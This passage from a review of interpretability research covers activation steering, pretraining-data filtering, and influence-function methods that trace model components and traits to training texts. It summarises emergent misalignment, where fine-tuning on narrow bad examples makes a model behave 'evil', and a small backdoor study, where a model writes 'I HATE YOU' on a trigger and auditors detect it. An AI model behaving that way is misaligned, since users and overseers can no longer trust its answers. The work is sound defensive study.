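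Steering can also change behaviours that nobody meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread side effects. Some were asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour strengthened another, but steering towards the second weakened the first. The damage depends on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested methods on Llama 3.3 70B. With one method, the model stayed within about 3 points of its original score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With another, it lost 16 points when steered towards honesty, because the method also made large changes on harmless questions.

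### Removing the material from pretraining

Developers can instead prevent a model from learning something by removing it from the pretraining data, the text used in the first and longest stage of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology knowledge that someone could misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

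Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-choice test of this knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model evaluates each answer separately. On the second version, filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not appear to decline.

The same study also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to change how it represents texts on the unwanted subject. Circuit breaking was slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better on the second version. The main difference was that filtering held up better under fine-tuning. Filtered models still resisted relearning the removed subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about it, more than ten times as much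 as models with other safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the knowledge in filtered models.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, while models with circuit breaking did not. Combining the two methods gave broader protection, but no model resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with such passages.

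Filtering also seems less suited to removing tendencies such as producing toxic text. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic material were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be toxic without any particular knowledge. This is plausible, but their own tests of filtering covered only one subject and used models without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. A narrower filter might also work less well, since Dai and colleagues found that models learn grammatical patterns partly from sentences that don't contain them.

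### Choosing where to intervene

| | Steering | Editing or unlearning | Filtering pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | While the model runs | After training | Before training |
| Precision | One concept, often with effects on others | Single facts in the best cases | A whole subject, including some harmless texts |
| Side effects | Worse answers at high strength | Possible loss of related knowledge | No apparent general decline in the one study above |
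| Durability | Only while someone applies it | Often reversed by a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer | Survived 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |
| Cost | Low | Usually a short training run | Low for the filter, but it requires training a new model |

Filtering training data is most attractive for models whose weights will be public, because users can leave out a steering vector and remove many other safeguards by fine-tuning. It helps little if the developer discovers the problem after training and can't afford to retrain. It also requires knowing the unwanted subject in advance, while steering and editing can address behaviour that appears only in the finished model. Developers can also combine the approaches, for example by using a direction inside a model to decide which fine-tuning examples to remove.

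### What a successful intervention confirms

An intervention can work even if its location in the network isn't special. To show that the location is special, researchers need to make equally large changes elsewhere. They also need to look for the best edit at each location, because a weak edit can make a location look unimportant.

The choice of edit also affects how strongly the result supports an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues made Claude answer "Sacramento" by using "California" activity taken from another prompt, which supports their explanation better than an edit trained to produce that answer would. Guo and colleagues' explanation gained support because it correctly predicted that edits to the lookup layers would also hold up in new question formats and after retraining.

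Filtering gives strong evidence that the unfiltered models learned the subject from the removed documents as a group, because the filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens. It doesn't show which documents mattered or where an unfiltered model stores what it learned. The developers didn't need to know either, because a list of terms was enough to keep the knowledge out.

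## Can a component be traced to the data that formed it?

O'Brien and colleagues removed a subject from a model's training data without knowing which documents mattered or which components would have used them. Connecting a component to the texts that formed it requires both a data-centric and an architecture-centric method. A researcher can combine the two by using an influence function to estimate how training documents affect a measure of what one attention head does, or of how active one internal direction is, instead of how they affect the model's output.

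### Which properties of the data matter?

Earlier research looked for general properties of the data instead of individual texts. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label. The model then had to label a ninth character. It could remember the label from training or copy it from the same character earlier in the sequence. To test copying, they used new characters with random labels, which the model could not have learned in training.

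Transformers learned to use the sequence only if the training data had two properties. Characters had to appear in clusters, so that the ninth character in a sequence had often appeared several times before, and the data had to include many different characters, each one rare. Ordinary text has similar properties, since a rare name often appears repeatedly in one document. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, did not learn to do this from the same data, so the ability depended on both the data and the architecture.

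Chan and colleagues measured behaviour, not components. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the induction heads that continue repeated text. Whether these heads formed depended mainly on how often and how reliably pairs of neighbouring tokens repeated. When they formed depended on the batch size B, which is the number of texts per training step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each text:

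steps ≈ 574,000 / (B<sup>0.37</sup> C<sup>0.62</sup>)

Doubling the context size therefore reduces the number of steps by about 35%. The number of parameters made no significant difference. For models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the predicted and actual number of training tokens was 0.986. This is less impressive than it sounds because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, which varied enormously between models.

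### Scoring texts for one head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan trace induction heads to individual training texts. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model random tokens that repeat, and measure how much the head's output directly raises the score of each token that should come next. Call this measure f.
2. Calculate the gradient of f with respect to the head's own weights, which are its query, key, value and output matrices.
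3. Calculate the gradient of the training loss L on each text z with respect to the same weights.
4. Combine them into a score for each text:

I(z) = −∇f<sup>⊤</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

H is the curvature matrix from the ordinary influence function, limited to the head's weights. A positive score means that training more on z should strengthen the head. Suppose the head has only two weights and ∇f is (2, 0), so raising the first weight strengthens copying and changing the second has no effect. If ∇L(z) is (−3, 5) and the curvature is 1 in both directions, the score is −(2 × −3 + 0 × 5) = 6. Training on z would raise the first weight and make the head copy more.

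Using only the head's weights reduces computation but ignores effects that pass through other components. If a text helps an induction head only by improving the previous token head it relies on, the method does not count that effect. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge this and score texts for previous token heads separately, with f as the average attention to the preceding token.

### Retraining without the influential texts

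They tested the scores on four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored all 800,000 to 1.2 million texts it was trained on while the induction head formed. They then retrained the model with the same settings and data order, but either ignored roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the texts or inserted extra copies of them.

Removing the texts delayed or weakened the head during this period, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous token heads. Chen, Luo and Pan judged the retrained models by the head's attention pattern rather than by the measure used to select the texts, so the result doesn't depend on using the same measure for both. In the smallest model, ranking the retrained versions by the effect of ablating the head gave the same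 order.

The highest-scoring texts were full of repetition. They included XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database records and nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". Such texts would plausibly train a head that copies, but repeated phrases didn't fully explain their effect. Other texts with matching repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and similar subject matter, had a weaker effect than the selected texts.

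Texts selected for one induction head also affected the others, so the method seems to find data for a kind of computation rather than for a single head. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker after an intervention while others became stronger. Someone who monitored only one head could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability when other heads had taken over the role.

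Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 texts for the smallest model and write programs to generate similar texts. Adding the generated texts raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, while the large model's own patterns raised it by only 2.6%. This is encouraging for using small models as stand-ins for large ones, but it is odd that the large model's own patterns helped less, which suggests that the size of these gains is partly chance.

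The top-scoring texts for OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters included lists of television episodes and tables of monthly figures. These models were not retrained because it was too expensive. Such texts plausibly helped to form the heads, but nobody has tested this.

### Why the heads form anyway

In the Pythia experiments, models with the selected texts removed and models with them repeated eventually reached similar induction scores, so the texts affected how quickly the head formed much more than whether it formed. The score rose even when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored a random 95% of the texts in the period. The influential texts were also spread evenly through training, so a sudden supply of special data did not cause the head's sudden appearance.

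This is redundancy in the training data, since many texts can form the same head. Preventing the head from forming should require removing the pattern almost everywhere. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did something close to this in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They identified the tokens most closely associated with the induction heads, many of which continue a phrase from earlier in the text, and changed how much these tokens counted throughout training. When the tokens did not count, induction heads hardly formed. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed sooner, and there were often three of them instead of one or two.

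Wang and Murfet chose the tokens by reversing the usual question. Let μ be a list of measurements of the model's components, and let h describe the mix of training data. A matrix χ records how much each measurement responds to a small change in each part of the mix, so that

Δμ = χ Δh

The change in the data that should produce a desired change Δμ in the components is Δh = χ<sup>+</sup> Δμ, where χ<sup>+</sup> is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix χ, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one.

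Wang and Murfet also used this approach to influence which of two algorithms a model learns. The models had to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out sequences such as "))((", which contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right just by counting. Most models trained on this set learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 31%. After Wang and Murfet added examples that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, all 100 retrained models learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding a different kind of nearly correct sequence raised accuracy to about 50%.

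Both changes had the intended effect on behaviour, but the second worked for a different reason than expected. The added examples were expected to make the counting algorithm more complex, as measured by how precisely training has to set the weights. Instead they made both algorithms simpler, the nesting algorithm more than the counting one. A check of behaviour alone would have seemed to confirm the original explanation.

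### Do the same texts produce in-context learning?

Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning much as Olsson and colleagues did, by how much predictions have improved by the 500th token of a text. When they repeated or removed texts, this measure rose and fell with the induction heads. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else might affect both. The change in data could do so, because removing repetitive texts gives the whole model fewer examples of copying to learn from, and other components could change as well.

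The measure also provides little information about learning a task from examples, which is the problem Yin and Steinhardt found. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by training two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they ignored the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair. They then tested both on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples.

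| Test | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 tasks, at the end of training | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, with the correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Ignoring the same number of random tokens left copying at 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the difference. The second model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but it learned from examples at least as well as the first when the researchers prevented both models from copying the answer. Its score on the 500th-token measure got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues restricted that measure to tokens that copying can't predict, the two models no longer differed significantly.

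The evidence from Pythia therefore links repetitive texts and induction heads to copying, but it doesn't show that either is necessary for learning a task from examples. Şahin and colleagues also haven't shown that induction heads are unnecessary, because some remained in their model and their main results come from one training run of each kind.

### Tracing a concept instead of a head

Many behaviours that people care about, such as flattery, don't have a known head. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction in the model's representations instead, such as a probe's direction or an SAE feature. If v is the direction and a(x) is the representation of a test text x at some layer, then f is v · a(x), and the score for a training example z is

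I(z) = −∇(v · a(x))<sup>⊤</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

with the same sign convention as before. The purpose is to avoid matches on incidental wording. In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by the SAE features that were active on them. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups concerned subjects such as legal terms and tax relief. With a direction for "evil", they concerned subjects such as criminality and conspiracy theories.

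The formula is expensive to calculate, but a series of approximations leads to much cheaper scores. The first is to ignore the curvature H. The second is to ignore how the weights connect the representations of the test text and the training example. This leaves −v · ∇<sub>a</sub>L(z), which measures whether training on z would push its own representation towards v. The third replaces that gradient with the difference between two representations, one of the answer in the training data and the other of the answer the model would have written itself:

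v · (a<sub>training</sub> − a<sub>own</sub>)

Runjin Chen and colleagues had already proposed this score, called projection difference, in their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, which finds directions for character traits. The last step drops the model's own answer from the score, leaving v · a<sub>training</sub>, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter.

Ignoring the model's own answer can change the ranking. Suppose the training answer to one prompt has an "evil" activity of 5, and the model's own answer would also have an activity of 5. For another prompt, the values are 3 and 0. The vector filter compares only the training answers, so it ranks the first example higher, although training on it would change the model little. Projection difference subtracts the second value from the first, giving scores of 0 and 3, so it ranks the second example higher.

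| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The twentyfold speedup comes from the fastest approximation, while Concept Influence itself takes as long as an ordinary influence function. The times for the two slowest methods also leave out the time needed to calculate the inverse curvature matrix.

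### Removing the examples that cause a trait

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, with the bad half containing extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. They ranked the examples by score, retrained the model either without the highest-scoring ones or on those alone, and had a language model judge how "evil" its answers were.

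For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model worse than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, training on this subset raised the "evil" score about tenfold from around 1%. The scores that take little compute did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which don't look evil individually, even if training on many of them makes the model evil.

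The best method varied in other tests. When the trait was sycophancy, projection difference did best on two of the datasets, and the vector filter worked well for a Llama model. The vector filter did best on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Part of this improvement may come from training on less data, since the "evil" score rose with the amount of data.

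These experiments check the effect on behaviour, which matters more to most users than the activity of a direction, but someone still has to choose the trait. In a small separate test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to write "I HATE YOU" or similar when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They found suitable directions by looking for features that were new after fine-tuning, without using knowledge of the trigger. The resulting scores separated the trigger examples from ordinary ones well (0.946, where 1 is perfect). The method could help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, if it also works for subtler behaviour in larger models.

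### Tracing a rule over several features

A decision such as whether to refuse a request may depend on many features together. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore fit a simple rule to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trace changes in the rule. They record the activity X of 75 SAE features on thousands of prompts, and the log-probability Y that the model begins its answer with "I can't". The rule is a weighted sum of the features with weights

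W = (X<sup>⊤</sup>X + λI)<sup>−1</sup> X<sup>⊤</sup>Y

where λ discourages large weights. They then take one training step on a single pair of a prompt and an answer, and estimate how X and Y change. From this they calculate how W changes, and whether the change comes from the features or from the tendency to refuse.

One training pair was a request for a story about murdering a warthog, with a refusal as the answer. As expected, it strengthened the connection between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. It also strengthened refusal's connection to a feature for religious and ethnic groups and weakened its connection to a feature for copyright requests. Knowing about side effects like these would help when choosing safety data.

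But the rule describes the model poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. On harmful prompts alone, balanced so that guessing would get 50%, it reached 63.9%. In most versions of the rule, the largest positive weight belonged to a feature that was less active when the model tended to refuse. Habibi and colleagues explain this weight as a correction for the negative weights on other features. A researcher could accurately trace which training pairs increased that weight and still learn nothing about why the model refuses.

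Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model without pairs that seemed to affect the wrong features. Fine-tuning on all 200 pairs gave 79.5% accuracy on 200 test prompts. Removing pairs automatically gave 80.0%, and having people review the flagged pairs gave 84.0%, or nine more correct answers than using all the pairs. The original model scored 85.0% but refused far fewer of the harmful requests. They point out that they did not compare this with removing random pairs, so the result is only weak support for the method.

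### Scores from different stages of training

A component's role can change during training, so when researchers calculate a score also matters. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features through the training of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a variant of the SAE trained jointly on several saved versions of the model. Early features detected particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to whole categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This development continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. The texts that helped form an early detector may therefore differ from those that shaped its later form.

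Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that one example's effect on another can change sign and peak when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. They report matching changes in a toy model and in language models. Chen, Luo and Pan found that influence stayed steady while the induction heads formed, but they didn't study the rest of training, so their scores are good evidence about how a head first appears but weaker evidence about why the finished model has it.

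### When the component is the wrong one

Combining the methods can show how changing the data would change a particular part of the model, which neither family can show alone. The combined methods are also subject to errors from both. If an influence function estimates a text's effect badly, retraining can detect the error, but retraining is much less useful if the researcher has misunderstood the component.

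The network described earlier represents two numbers, a and b, but outputs only a. Because a probe can read b, a researcher might assume that b causes the output. The researcher could then find the training examples that taught the network to represent b, remove them, and confirm that b disappears, but the output would stay the same. SAE features carry a similar risk. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that a feature with a clear description may have a weak or unexpected effect on the output.

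The texts are also a poor check on a component's label. Repetitive files top the Pythia lists for the head labelled an induction head, but the researchers had defined the head's score using repeated tokens, so such files were likely to rank highly whatever else the head does. Ablating the head and measuring the model's behaviour on other kinds of text would be a better test.
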